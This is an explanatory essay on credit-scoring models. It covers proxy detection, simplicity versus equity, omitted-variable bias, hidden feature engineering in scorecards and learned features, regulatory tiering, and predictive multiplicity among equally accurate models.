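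The same strictness can flag a model that favours nobody. A score of X₁ − X₂ equals 2U, which is unrelated to group. But its component X₁ has an association of 0.25 with group and an influence of one third on the score. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting the threshold for either measure much above 0.05, so this score would count as proxy use. An overseer who finds a proxy therefore knows where to look, but still has to check whether it makes applicants worse off.

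### How the search works

A model with 90 inputs has more than 10²⁷ combinations of whole terms, and infinitely many once fractions are allowed. To avoid testing each one, Yeom and colleagues treat each term as an arrow whose squared length is its variance. The association of a component is the squared cosine of the angle between its arrow and Z's. A component with an association of at least ε must lie in a cone around the direction of Z, or around the opposite direction if the correlation is negative. In each cone, the algorithm looks for the longest arrow that the model's terms can form. If both of these arrows have an influence below δ, the model contains no proxy at those thresholds. In the example, with ε at 0.8, the longest arrow is X₁ + X₂ + ½X₃, with an influence of 0.625.

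The problem of finding the longest arrow is not convex, so standard methods aren't guaranteed to solve it exactly. Yeom and colleagues therefore also use an approximation that replaces the length of the combined arrow with the sum of its parts' lengths, which is never smaller. This gives a second-order cone program, which software can solve efficiently. The approximation never misses a proxy, but it can wrongly flag something as a proxy. In the example, it gives an influence of 3.1 instead of 0.625.

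The researchers ran the search on two policing datasets, and it took less than a second. One dataset came from the Strategic Subject List, a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. They had no access to the model, so they fitted a linear regression to its scores for 290,085 people, using the same eight inputs as the model. They found only weak proxies for race. Among components with an association with race of at least 0.02, the greatest influence was 0.23. Among those with an association of at least 0.04, it was 0.04. Proxies for gender were weaker still.

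They then marked gang membership as exempt, meaning that its use is treated as justified even though it is tied to race, much as a lender might justify using late payments. Every component not covered by this exemption had an association with race below 0.033. But the regression explained only about 80 percent of the variation in the real scores, so the result doesn't show that the police model itself is free of unjustified proxies for race. The analysis also assumes that using gang membership is justified.

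The other dataset covered 1,994 US communities. Yeom and colleagues used it to build a deliberately naive model, a linear regression that predicted violent crime rates from 90 inputs, none of which directly measured race. Z was the difference between the Black and white shares of each community's population. Its association was 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the model's predictions. The search found a component made from 58 of the inputs that had an association with Z of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34, while the best single input had an association of only 0.73. Another component had an association of 0.40 and varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output, because other inputs cancelled most of its variation. Exempting any one input made little difference, since related inputs formed nearly the same proxy.

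These real data show the same pattern as the worked example, though they describe communities, not loan applicants. Inputs can therefore combine into a strong proxy in an ordinary regression. The study does not establish how often this happens in credit models.

Defenders of simple models can rightly reply that the search for proxies is fast because the model is linear. Yeom and colleagues say that their algorithms rely on properties specific to linear regression, and that the earlier, more general method took too much computation to use at scale on real models. The algorithms would also work on a scorecard, since its total is a sum of points, and on the log-odds inside a logistic regression, but not on boosted trees. Linear models are easier to oversee in this respect, but the overseer gets the benefit only by running a computation on applicants' records with group labels, not by reading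 the weights. A rule that excused linear models from testing would therefore exempt the models that are easier to test.

### What a model loses when it leaves information out

Developers often make a model simple by using fewer inputs. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) examines how this affects a disadvantaged group. It assumes a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts a fixed share of them. Each applicant has a true value, which for a loan could be the probability of repayment. The value depends only on the applicant's features, so two people with identical features have the same value whichever group they belong to. One group is disadvantaged because its members less often have the features that go with high value. Specifically, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants must rise with every increase in value. The paper also assumes that average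 values never tie by coincidence.

The decision-maker simplifies a formula by sorting applicants into cells whose members match on some features, ignoring the other features, and scoring everyone in a cell at the cell's average true value. Dropping a variable and using a short decision tree are both examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge the resulting rule by its efficiency (the average true value of the people accepted) and its equity (the share of those people who come from the disadvantaged group).

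Suppose 1,000 people, half from group A and half from group B, apply for 500 loans. Each applicant's chance of repaying is 0.9 or 0.7, depending on a single variable. In group A, 75 percent have the better value of that variable, and in group B, 25 percent do. If the lender uses the variable, also knowing an applicant's group doesn't improve its predictions, because applicants with the same value repay at the same rate in both groups. If the lender drops the variable, it estimates a 0.8 chance for everyone and can only choose at random. Group membership would then improve its predictions, because the average chance of repaying is 0.85 in group A and 0.75 in group B.

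| How the lender picks 500 borrowers | Loans to group B | Expected repayments |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots | 250 | 400 |
| Use group membership only | 0 | 425 |
| Use the variable only | 125 | 450 |
| Accept the 125 stronger group B applicants, then draw lots for the rest | about 286 | about 407 |

A lender that cares only about repayment gains 25 repayments by lending to nobody in group B, including the 125 people there with a repayment rate of 0.9. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this incentive always appears under their assumptions. If a rule ignores group membership and puts people of different true value in the same cell, splitting its cells by group raises efficiency and lowers equity. This happens because a larger share of the advantaged group has the higher values in any such cell, so its average is higher. Splitting the cell therefore moves the advantaged group up the ranking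 and the other group down.

Group membership can be more useful to a lender than a feature that helps determine whether an applicant is worth accepting. In another of their examples, an applicant is worth accepting if they have at least two of three features. Suppose each feature is present in 90 percent of the advantaged group and 10 percent of the other. A lender that accepts half of all applicants and can check only one thing about each does best by checking group membership. About 97 percent of those it accepts are then worth accepting, compared with 91 percent if it checks any one of the three features.

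Kleinberg and Mullainathan's better-known theorem is that for every simple rule, some more complicated rule is at least as efficient and at least as equitable at every acceptance rate, and strictly better on both counts at some rate. They prove this by taking a few people out of a cell and ranking them separately. In the lending example, these are the group B applicants with the better value, as in the last row of the table. In other cases, they take the weakest members of the advantaged group out of a cell and rank them lower. The hardest case is a rule whose cells each contain only one group. They show that such a rule must rank some advantaged applicants above disadvantaged applicants with identical features, and this ordering can be corrected.

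Replacing a scorecard with a more complex model does not necessarily help a disadvantaged group. The improved rule in the table uses group membership to decide whom to accept first, and a US lender that did this with race would be treating applicants unequally. The lender can lawfully put the variable back and rank everyone by it, but while expected repayments then rise from 400 to 450, group B's loans fall from 250 to 125. In this example, any rule that ignores group and beats drawing lots must favour the better value, which three times as many people have in group A as in group B, so the lender must again trade accuracy against equity. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a similar case, in which the most detailed ranking is less equitable than a simple one at some acceptance rates. They allow group membership in the analysis partly because lawmakers need to know the disadvantages of banning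 its use.

The assumptions are also demanding. No lender can confirm that disadvantage holds at every level, because none observes its applicants' true repayment probabilities. A lower average for the disadvantaged group does not establish it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a population in which that group has the lower average overall but the higher average within each cell, an instance of Simpson's paradox, and adding group membership to the formula then helps the group.

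The theorems also don't cover linear models, because their scores need not equal the true average of the people who receive them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear approximation. "Simple" in their theorems refers to how much information a model discards, not to its model class. Boosted trees restricted to three inputs treat everyone with the same three values alike, just as a scorecard does. A logistic regression with several hundred inputs may discard very little information.

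### Why deleting race or sex does not delete its influence

Lenders may not score people by race or sex, so they leave these characteristics out before fitting a model. But if group membership helps to predict repayment, the fitting procedure will give weight to whatever inputs carry information about it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias and have a formula for its size. Suppose ability to repay depends on bX + cZ and the lender leaves out Z. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear regression, then gives X a weight of

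b + c × Cov(X, Z) / Var(X)

The second part is the effect of the deleted characteristic, which X has picked up.

In the three-input score, proxies can restore the whole gap between groups after the lender deletes Z. Suppose ability to repay is 2Z + X₃, perhaps because Z is tied to family wealth that the lender can't see. The lender deletes Z and fits a regression on X₁ and X₃. X₁ has no effect of its own, so b is 0, but the regression gives it a weight of 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. The groups' averages on X₁ differ by two, so this weight restores one point of the original four-point gap. If the lender adds X₂, least squares sets all three weights to 1, and the whole gap returns without anyone intending it. Short scorecards can therefore offer some protection, since one imperfect proxy restored only a quarter of the gap, but a linear regression with enough inputs does not.

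In *The Input Fallacy*, the legal scholar Talia Gillis (2022) uses this to make a broader argument against regulating credit models by their inputs. She used mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, with more than 40 variables each. She predicted whether an applicant was older than the local median, and whether they were married, from the other variables. She scored the predictions by the area under the curve, the chance that a prediction ranks a random member of one category above a random member of the other. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Age scored 0.84 and marital status 0.90. A model that receives neither characteristic can therefore still use most of the information in them.

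Gillis trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants to predict default, then applied it to 2,000 others. Leaving out race and the ten variables most correlated with it narrowed the gap in median predicted risk between white and minority applicants but did not close it. Some of the narrowing occurred only because a model with less information gives everyone more similar predictions. The applications were real, but Gillis simulated the defaults by modelling which applications lenders had turned down and adjusting the rates to match public default statistics. Her results therefore show that real application data contain enough information for the mechanism to work, but they don't measure the gap at any actual lender.

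Regulators have considered relying on the kind of check that fails here. In 2019, the federal housing department proposed letting a defendant answer a disparate-impact claim by showing that none of its algorithm's factors was a close proxy for a protected characteristic. The department dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020. Under that provision, a lender using X₁ + X₂ + X₃ could have correctly argued that neither X₁ nor X₂ was a close proxy on its own. Gillis adds that there is no clean way to define a proxy. Postcodes are the standard example of a proxy for race, but they also reflect local house prices, which affect default. Usually nobody can separate the part of an input that predicts default from the part that stands in for race.

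Deleting the characteristic can even widen the gap. Gillis gives an example in which two groups are equally able and equally likely to repay, but colleges discriminate against one of them. A regression that uses only college attendance predicts more defaults in that group, because fewer of its members attended. When the regression also includes race, college attendance can imply a different risk for each group, and the groups' predicted risks move closer together. Both versions are linear regressions with at most two inputs, about as easy to understand as a model can be. Gillis doubts that a lender could lawfully use the version that includes race, and notes that including race can also widen a gap when race itself predicts default.

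*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a stricter way to screen inputs, the "Input Accountability Test," based on employment-discrimination law. As Gillis describes it, the test splits each input into a part that predicts creditworthiness and a remainder, and excludes the input if the remainder is correlated with a protected characteristic. In the example, X₁ and X₂ would both fail because, among people with the same ability to repay, members of the lower-scoring group average two points less on each. X₃ would fail too, leaving the lender with no inputs, even though it is unrelated to group among applicants as a whole. Members of the lower-scoring group need four more points of X₃ to reach the same ability to repay, so X₃ is correlated with group among people of equal ability.

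Gillis fears a similar result with real credit data. She doubts that even traditional credit inputs would pass the test, and thinks it might end up prohibiting individual pricing altogether. Less accurate predictions can also hurt the people the test is meant to protect, because a lender that can't tell which applicants without a credit history are safe may refuse them all. She proposes that regulators instead run a lender's model on a set of hypothetical borrowers and examine the prices it produces. She thinks only empirical work can settle whether more data and more flexible models widen or narrow group gaps, and Blattner and colleagues have examined that question with real credit records.

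## What the inputs of a simple model can conceal

The proofs and searches in the previous section took a model's inputs as given, but developers compute most inputs from other data before fitting the model. *A Vertical Federated Learning Method for Interpretable Scorecard* (2020) notes that scorecards seldom use variables in their original form. Adding up the points is only the last step of a longer calculation, and the easiest to check.

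### Grouping values into bins

Developers usually call the bands on a scorecard "bins". Poretschkin's two scorecards were built from data on the same borrowers but differed in how their bins were set. For the card behind the three-characteristic miniature, an analyst set the cut points by hand. For the other, software fitted a decision tree to each characteristic and used the tree's splits as cut points. On both cards, each bin had to hold at least 5 percent of borrowers, and default rates had to move in one direction from bin to bin, with a few exceptions.

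| | Semi-automatic card | Manual card |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the cut points | A decision tree for each characteristic | An analyst |
| Who picks the characteristics | Software, which adds them one at a time until accuracy stops improving enough | An analyst, who drops weak ones and any without an intuitive explanation |
| Chance of ranking a random repayer above a random defaulter (AUC) | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |

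The two scorecards are about equally accurate, but their different cut points change individual borrowers' scores. On the manual scorecard, a borrower who uses 11 percent of her credit card limits and one who uses 29 percent both get 16 points. The semi-automatic scorecard gives 23 points to the first borrower and 13 to the second, which implies that the first borrower's odds of repaying are 1.4 times the second's.

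The manual card also has a bin for missing income, worth 2 points. The woman who scored 569 lost 2 points for earning 4,200 a month, so she would have scored 4 points higher if the lender had no income on file for her. The data support this difference, since 5.5 percent of borrowers with no recorded income defaulted, compared with 7.8 percent of those earning between 4,000 and 5,382. But the table of points doesn't show why those with no recorded income defaulted less often, or whether the pattern would last once applicants learned to leave the box empty.

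Poretschkin argues that regulators can't classify a scorecard under the EU's AI Act from its final model alone. The table of points doesn't show how the card was built. Poretschkin grades a card by the most data-driven step in its workflow. The semi-automatic card, whose cut points come from a decision tree, therefore ranks with decision trees, while the manual card ranks with plain logistic regression. The Act might then cover one card and not the other, even though both use the same bins for late payments and their points for those bins differ by at most one. The semi-automatic card's grade would fall if an analyst replaced all the tree's cut points by hand, but not if the analyst only merged a few similar bins.

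### Weight of evidence

The developer next replaces each bin with its weight of evidence, as in the miniature scorecard. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, write the formula in counts:

WoE = ln[(g/G) / (b/B)]

Here g and b are the numbers of good borrowers (who repaid) and bad borrowers (who defaulted) in the bin, and G and B are the totals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 good borrowers and 40 of 100 bad ones had at least two late payments. The weight of evidence for this bin is ln(0.10/0.40) = −1.39. The other 900 good and 60 bad borrowers form a second bin, whose weight of evidence is ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41.

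If the card used no other characteristic, logistic regression would give this one a weight of exactly 1, and the first bin would be worth −1.39 × 28.9, or about −40 points. The card would show the same −40 if the developer had only 100 good borrowers and 10 bad ones, with 10 of the good and 4 of the bad in that bin. But in this smaller sample, moving one of the four defaulters to the other bin would change the points to −32, while in the larger sample moving one would change them only to −39. An examiner can't tell from the card which sample the developer had, or which years it covered.

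The coding does make one check easy. As *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* notes, the points automatically follow the bins' default rates, so an examiner only has to confirm that each characteristic's weight has the right sign.

### Ratios, averages and other models' scores

Some inputs combine several facts about the applicant. Poretschkin's data include a debt ratio, which is monthly debt payments, alimony and living costs divided by gross income. Suppose a scorecard uses both income and this ratio, and an applicant whose payments and living costs total 1,600 a month takes a pay cut from 4,000 to 3,200. Her ratio rises from 40 to 50 percent, so she can lose points on both lines, and the income line alone understates the pay cut's effect on her score. The ratio also treats someone who has 1,500 left from 3,000 the same as someone who has 5,000 left from 10,000.

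Other inputs describe people other than the applicant. A lender might score applicants by the average default rate in their area or at their college, which can also make the input a proxy for race. Developers have to decide how far to trust averages from small groups. Suppose 3 of 10 past borrowers from a college defaulted, a rate of 30 percent, while the overall rate is 10 percent. A common remedy is to add imaginary borrowers who default at the overall rate. Adding 10 gives 4 defaults among 20 borrowers, or 20 percent, and adding 50 gives 8 among 60, or 13 percent. If the card then shows only "college tier 2", the reader can't see that the tier depends on how many imaginary borrowers were added. *Interpretable vs Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection* (2026) tested this and other kinds of coding on payment fraud. Changing only how categories such as email domains were turned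 into numbers shifted AUC by about 0.01, several times the difference between Poretschkin's two cards.

A credit bureau's score is itself the output of a model. Suppose a lender's scorecard awards 10 points for a bureau score above 680 and deducts 5 for anything lower, and a first late payment takes an applicant's bureau score from 700 to 650. She goes from +8 to −14 on the scorecard's late-payment line, a loss of 22 points, and loses another 15 through the bureau score. The late payment therefore lowers her total by 37 points, though the late-payment line accounts for only 22. If the bureau later changes its model, the lender's decisions can change even though its scorecard stays the same.

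### A neural network ends in a logistic regression

A neural network that predicts repayment finishes with the same calculation as a scorecard:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

*Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018) concludes that a neural network classifier is equivalent to a logistic regression on the features from its hidden layers. The difference is that the network learns these features along with the weights, as *A Very Brief Introduction to Machine Learning With Applications to Communication Systems* (2018) explains.

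One of these features might be

h₁ = max(0, 2 × share of card limits in use + number of late payments − 2)

For someone within her limits who has no late payments, h₁ is always zero. For someone with one late payment, it is 0.4 at 70 percent card use and 0.8 at 90 percent. Card use therefore counts against people only if they have also paid late. A scorecard with separate lines for the two can't represent this, but the last layer contains only a weight times h₁.

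A lender can split such a network in two and call the first part data preparation and the second part a logistic regression. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, but the lender can now say it uses a simple model.

### Learned features in recent credit models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultGNN*, built a system of this kind for lending to Korean businesses. Their neural network estimates a firm's default risk from tax invoices, using information about the firm's trading partners and those partners' partners. They put its score into a logistic regression with one other input, a credit rating agency's existing score, which also comes from logistic regression. The final formula has two weights and a constant, fewer numbers than the miniature scorecard has.

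In a simulation of lending decisions for about 1.2 million companies and 197,000 sole proprietors, the combined model approved more firms than the agency's score alone. The approval rate rose from 51.6 to 58.5 percent for companies and from 36.1 to 47.2 percent for sole proprietors. The default rate among approved firms stayed at 0.41 percent for companies and fell from 0.14 to 0.11 percent for sole proprietors. However, a shopkeeper could lose a loan because her supplier's customer had defaulted, and nobody could learn this from the final formula.

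Digital banks have developed similar features for consumers. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 24 billion events from 26 million Revolut user records, including payments, app use and messages. The networks learned by filling in hidden parts of the records. The researchers then froze the networks and fitted logistic regressions to their outputs, which in the largest version were at least 1,024 numbers per user. They also tried fine-tuning, which adjusts a small part of the network for each task.

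For predicting default within 12 months, the largest fine-tuned version improved AUC by 12.4 percent over a model built for the task. It improved average precision, which is higher when defaulters are concentrated among the people ranked riskiest, by 130 percent. Fine-tuning beat the plain logistic regression on frozen features by only 1.5 and 10.3 percent on these measures, which implies that the regression itself beat the model built for the task by about 11 and 109 percent. Ostroukhov and colleagues publish only relative figures, and when defaults are rare, average precision can start so low that doubling it is a small absolute gain.

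At Nubank, learned features already affect credit decisions for more than 100 million people. In *Your Spending Needs Attention*, Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) combined 291 conventional inputs, including bureau scores, with a network that learns features from raw transactions. This improved AUC by 1.25 percent over boosted trees that used only the conventional inputs. The combined model's last stage is another neural network, so it is not simple. But feeding the learned features to boosted trees instead still improved AUC by 0.97 percent, so most of the gain came from the features rather than the final model.

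Learned features can also carry information that a lender isn't allowed to use. Polleti, Santana and Fontes (2025), in *Open Banking Foundational Model*, trained networks on the transactions of 10 million North American bank accounts and fitted a separate logistic regression for each of 19 predictions. The learned features predicted account holders' gender and age better than hand-built features did, though the hand-built ones were best at three of the six predictions about payment risk. The researchers rescaled every result so that the best method scored 1 and the worst 0, so the scores don't show how accurate each method was. A lender using such features for credit would have to test whether they reveal gender or age, because the weights in its own regression wouldn't show it.

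### Which tier?

Kim and colleagues' system belongs in the lowest tier if a regulator sorts models by their final formula, but with neural networks if it sorts them by their most complex component, as Poretschkin does. Sorting by the most complex component is better because lenders then gain nothing by relabelling the early layers of a network as data preparation. The European Central Bank's proposed exemption for regression has a similar safeguard, since it does not cover regressions that are part of a more complex AI system.

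Classifying a scorecard by the models behind its inputs would also affect ordinary scorecards. One that includes a bureau score would move up a tier if the bureau switched to boosted trees, and the lender might not know about the switch. The regulator could instead classify only the model the lender built, but then a lender could buy a neural network's score from an outside company and stay in the lowest tier. A workable rule would probably have to require bureaus and other suppliers to disclose how they produce their scores.

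A single tier for a whole system can also conceal differences between applicants. Kanziga and colleagues add a boosted-tree correction to a logistic regression and calculate what share of each prediction comes from the regression. If the regression gives 0.20 and the correction adds 0.10, the share is 67 percent. They class a prediction as opaque, or driven by machine learning, if the share is under 70 percent. They had no suitable African loan data, so they instead predicted who had a bank account in four East African countries. The rate of opaque predictions was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points higher for people with at most primary schooling than for those with more.

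The measure itself may produce part of these gaps. A given correction makes up a larger share of a small probability than of a large one, so groups with fewer bank accounts will tend to look more opaque. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on which outcome the model predicts. If the model in the example predicted the opposite outcome, 0.20 would become 0.80 and the regression's share would rise to 89 percent.

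### Features that people can understand

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with staff who used a linear regression to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The model had more than 400 features, which people had chosen and described in ordinary language. Most of the staff's confusion and distrust nevertheless came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. Some wording was awkward, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One expert couldn't believe that missing birth dates for both parents should lower a child's risk, much like the bonus for missing income.

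Zytek and colleagues drew on this and four other projects, none of them in lending, to list properties that users may need features to have. A feature is readable if its name makes sense to the user, understandable if it refers to something she can reason about, and meaningful if she has reason to think it is related to the outcome. It is simulatable if she could recompute it from the raw data. The list comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison, and the researchers found little else to build on. Only one of the 106 papers they reviewed had measured how interpretable features were in a study with users.

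### Accurate reasons that don't help

Reason codes, the standard phrases that lenders use in adverse action notices, depend on the model's inputs. Suppose the woman who scored 569 receives the reason "balances too high compared with credit limits". The reason is accurate, but she doesn't know where the bins end, and the notice doesn't have to tell her that, the cutoff, or how repaying debt would change her score. She owes 3,500 on limits of 5,000. Repaying 500 would lower her card use to 60 percent and raise her score to 584, which is still below the cutoff of 590. Repaying 2,000 would raise her score to 600, and she would pass.

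Engineered features make the reasons less useful still. "Default rate at your college" would be accurate but describes something she can't change, and "bureau score too low" leaves her to find out what lowered it. With learned features, the factor that the lender actually scored might be number 611 of 1,024. To write anything intelligible, the lender would have to estimate which transactions produced that number, and the estimate could be wrong. (Conventional notices can be wrong too, as Massachusetts alleged of the student lender Earnest's.)

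According to O'Shaughnessy, US lawmakers wanted the notices to help people improve their credit or correct errors, and to discourage discrimination. Some analysts doubt that the notices achieve the first aim, because people can rarely act on them. Discouraging discrimination depends less on the applicant. One lender's officer argued that developers choosing variables have to consider whether they are comfortable disclosing them publicly. This works for a variable with a clear meaning, such as "default rate at your college", but hardly for feature 611.

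### What lenders can document and check

Defenders of simple models can reply that these are faults of particular inputs that lenders can fix. A lender can document each bin's cut points and counts, how it treats missing values, and which model produced any score it uses. O'Shaughnessy notes that the 2011 US guidance for banks, since replaced, already called for records of design choices, data sources and assumptions. Building on Zytek and colleagues' idea of a simulatable feature, lenders could test the documentation by giving it to an outsider, along with an applicant's raw records, and seeing whether the outsider can reproduce the points.

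Lenders can also impose monotonicity constraints, which require the score to move in only one direction as an input increases. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) defines the rule as holding for every pair of cases that differ only in the constrained inputs. For example, if two applicants differ only in their debt, the one with more debt must never score higher. An examiner can check this on a scorecard by reading down each list of points.

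An examiner who reads each input's list of points separately can miss problems, however. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) found models that passed the check for each input but sometimes treated a longer delay in payment as better than a shorter one. Poretschkin's manual card has the same fault. It deducts 25 points for one or more payments 60–89 days late. For payments 30–59 days late, it gives 8 points for none and deducts 14 for one. Someone with one delay of each length therefore gets −25 − 14 = −39 points, while someone with two delays of 60–89 days gets −25 + 8 = −17, which is 22 points higher for a worse record. A borrower who already has one delay of 60–89 days and is 50 days late on another bill could raise her score by waiting until day 60. The card is simple enough that the fault is easy to confirm and correct, but an examiner has to compare applicants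 on several inputs at once to find it.

Complex models can also be made monotonic. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) compared boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets. The constraints typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2 percent on large datasets and by 2 to 3 percent on smaller ones with many constrained inputs. An AUC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.798 in the first case and about 0.78 in the second. With learned features, constraining only the final regression would achieve nothing, because nobody knows whether a higher value of feature 611 should count for or against an applicant. The constraint has to cover the whole calculation, from the raw records to the score.

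Requiring meaningful inputs reduces predictive performance only slightly when the data are conventional. When Poretschkin's analyst set the bins and chose the characteristics by hand, the AUC was only 0.0015 lower. The loss can be much larger with transaction data. Braithwaite and colleagues' 1.25 percent is a fair estimate for one large lender, since both of their models used the same data sources. Kim and colleagues found a far larger gap when they gave a logistic regression readable counts of each firm's defaulted trading partners. On the 2021 data, its AUC was 0.71, barely better than without the counts, while their network reached 0.79.

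## Tests on data: equally accurate models that disagree

Poretschkin's two scorecards ranked borrowers about equally well but gave some of them noticeably different scores. Such disagreement is common, because many formulas can fit the same records about equally well yet approve different people. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. An examiner may therefore understand every line of a lender's scorecard and still not know why the lender chose it over an equally accurate one that would have approved a rejected applicant.

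### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how much such models disagree. They start with a baseline model h₀, the most accurate one in some class H. They use linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of inputs with a cutoff, as a lender does with a scorecard. If R(h) is the share of people for whom model h predicts wrongly, the Rashomon set for a margin ε is

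{h in H : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε}

If the best scorecard misjudges 10 percent of applicants and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every scorecard that misjudges 11 percent or fewer. Marx and colleagues allow a margin because a model that does slightly worse on past data may do better on new people.

Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the lender switched to a single other model in the set.

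Marx and colleagues give a small example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose 100 applicants fall into four groups of 25, according to whether they have a credit card and whether they have a car loan. Everyone with exactly one of the two repays, and everyone else defaults. A model based on a weighted sum can get at most three of the four groups right, and there are four ways to do that, each with 25 errors. Any two of these four models disagree about 50 applicants, so discrepancy is 50 percent. Ambiguity is 100 percent, because every applicant would get a different prediction from at least one of the other models.

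Accuracy alone doesn't show how much two models disagree. Suppose two scorecards make yes-or-no predictions and each misclassifies 100 of the same 1,000 applicants. They disagree only on applicants whom one gets right and the other gets wrong. If they share 90 errors, each has 10 of its own, so they disagree on 20 applicants, compared with 200 if they share none. If their errors were statistically independent, they would share about 10 and disagree on about 180.

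Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy cannot exceed 2R(h₀) + ε, which is twice the baseline model's error rate plus the margin of extra error allowed. The limit therefore falls as the baseline becomes more accurate. If a baseline scorecard misclassifies 10 percent of applicants and the margin is one percentage point, the limit is 21 percent.

### How much linear models disagree

Marx and colleagues computed both measures exactly on eight US criminal-justice datasets, mostly about rearrest. With a margin of one point, the predictions for between 4 and 53 percent of people depended on the choice of model. On data about people courts had assessed with COMPAS, ambiguity was 44 percent and discrepancy was 17 percent. The best linear classifier got 32.7 percent of those people wrong, so the theoretical limit on discrepancy was 66 percent.

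The figures for lending would probably differ. Most borrowers repay, so credit models usually make fewer errors than this, and Marx and colleagues had rebalanced their data so that both outcomes were equally common. Ambiguity can also differ greatly between groups. In the data on rearrest for violent crimes, it was 72.9 percent for African Americans and 37.2 percent for white people.

Lenders also use predicted probabilities, for example to set interest rates, and these can conflict even when the yes-or-no predictions agree. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, show two models that classify everyone identically but put one person's risk at 9.3 and 40 percent. They extended both measures to logistic regression, counting a conflict when a person's estimated risk changed by at least 20 percentage points. They report these results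 for a margin of 1 percent:

| Prediction | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

For apnoea, nearly every patient had some rival model that would change their estimate by 20 points, but no single rival did this to more than 1.2 percent of patients. This is because the researchers searched for rivals one person at a time. They forced the model to give that person a different probability, then checked whether it still fitted the data almost as well. It often did, especially for people with unusual records. Among people with more than 20 exact duplicates in the data, fewer than 10 percent had ambiguous estimates. Ambiguity is therefore the relevant measure for an applicant asking whether another model would have treated her differently, while discrepancy measures how many decisions a lender could change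 by replacing its model.

In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) studied German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 applicants. Models within two points of the best model in accuracy differed from it on an average of 12 percent of predictions. But they counted every possible assignment of yes and no to the 1,000 applicants as a model, including many that no sensible formula would produce.

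The results for linear classifiers and logistic regressions are more relevant to tiering, because each study compared models of the same simple type. Two lenders could both use logistic regression, report the same accuracy, and refuse different people.

Complex models also disagree, though not necessarily more than simple ones. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on medical images. They made 50 copies of each network, which differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The copies disagreed on the diagnosis in 1.2 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and network. Larger networks disagreed less than smaller ones when they were more accurate, and about as much when they were not. Images differ greatly from loan records, but the pattern fits Marx and colleagues' limit, which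 depends on the model's error rate and not on its complexity.

### Why reading a model can't justify choosing it

Suppose the lender that gave the woman 569 points had also fitted a second scorecard with the same error rate that would have given her 592, just above the cutoff of 590. An examiner can check every deduction on the first scorecard but can't tell from it why the lender didn't use the second.

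Marx and colleagues found an example in the COMPAS data. The best linear classifier predicted that a certain person would be rearrested. Another linear classifier predicted the opposite, with the same error rates of 32.7 percent on the data used to fit it and 33.4 percent on new data. On a common scale, the first model added 0.5 to the score of anyone aged 25 or under, and the second added 10.3. Someone who read only one of the models would conclude that youth hardly matters or that it matters a lot, depending on which one they read. Each formula accurately describes how its model makes predictions, but neither is good evidence about what causes rearrest.

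Picking the model with the best test result doesn't solve the problem if the differences could be due to chance. Lockfisch and colleagues found that all but two of their 1,000 main models were statistically indistinguishable from the best of their kind. Models that did well on one set of test images often did worse on another.

A lender could reply that it has to use some model and that choosing one of several equally good ones wrongs nobody. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly agree in *Allocation Multiplicity*. They prefer to define a choice as arbitrary only if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes, and every model in the Rashomon set serves them. They add that relying on one model can still be unfair, for instance if it is used so widely that the same people are turned down everywhere. And if several models serve the lender's purposes equally well, it can't defend a gap between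 groups by saying that accuracy required this particular model.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the law should require lenders to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models, because a lender can hardly call a model "necessary" if reasonable effort would uncover an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. The argument now matters mainly for home loans and under state law.

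The law has never settled how close an alternative model's performance must be to the current model's. The online lender Upstart and its fair-lending monitor also disagreed about this. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three standards that lenders use. Some accept a model within 1 or 2 percentage points of the current one, some accept one within the current model's margin of statistical error, and others accept any model that still beats the previous version. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on interviews with people in the field, found that search methods varied greatly between companies. A few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance.

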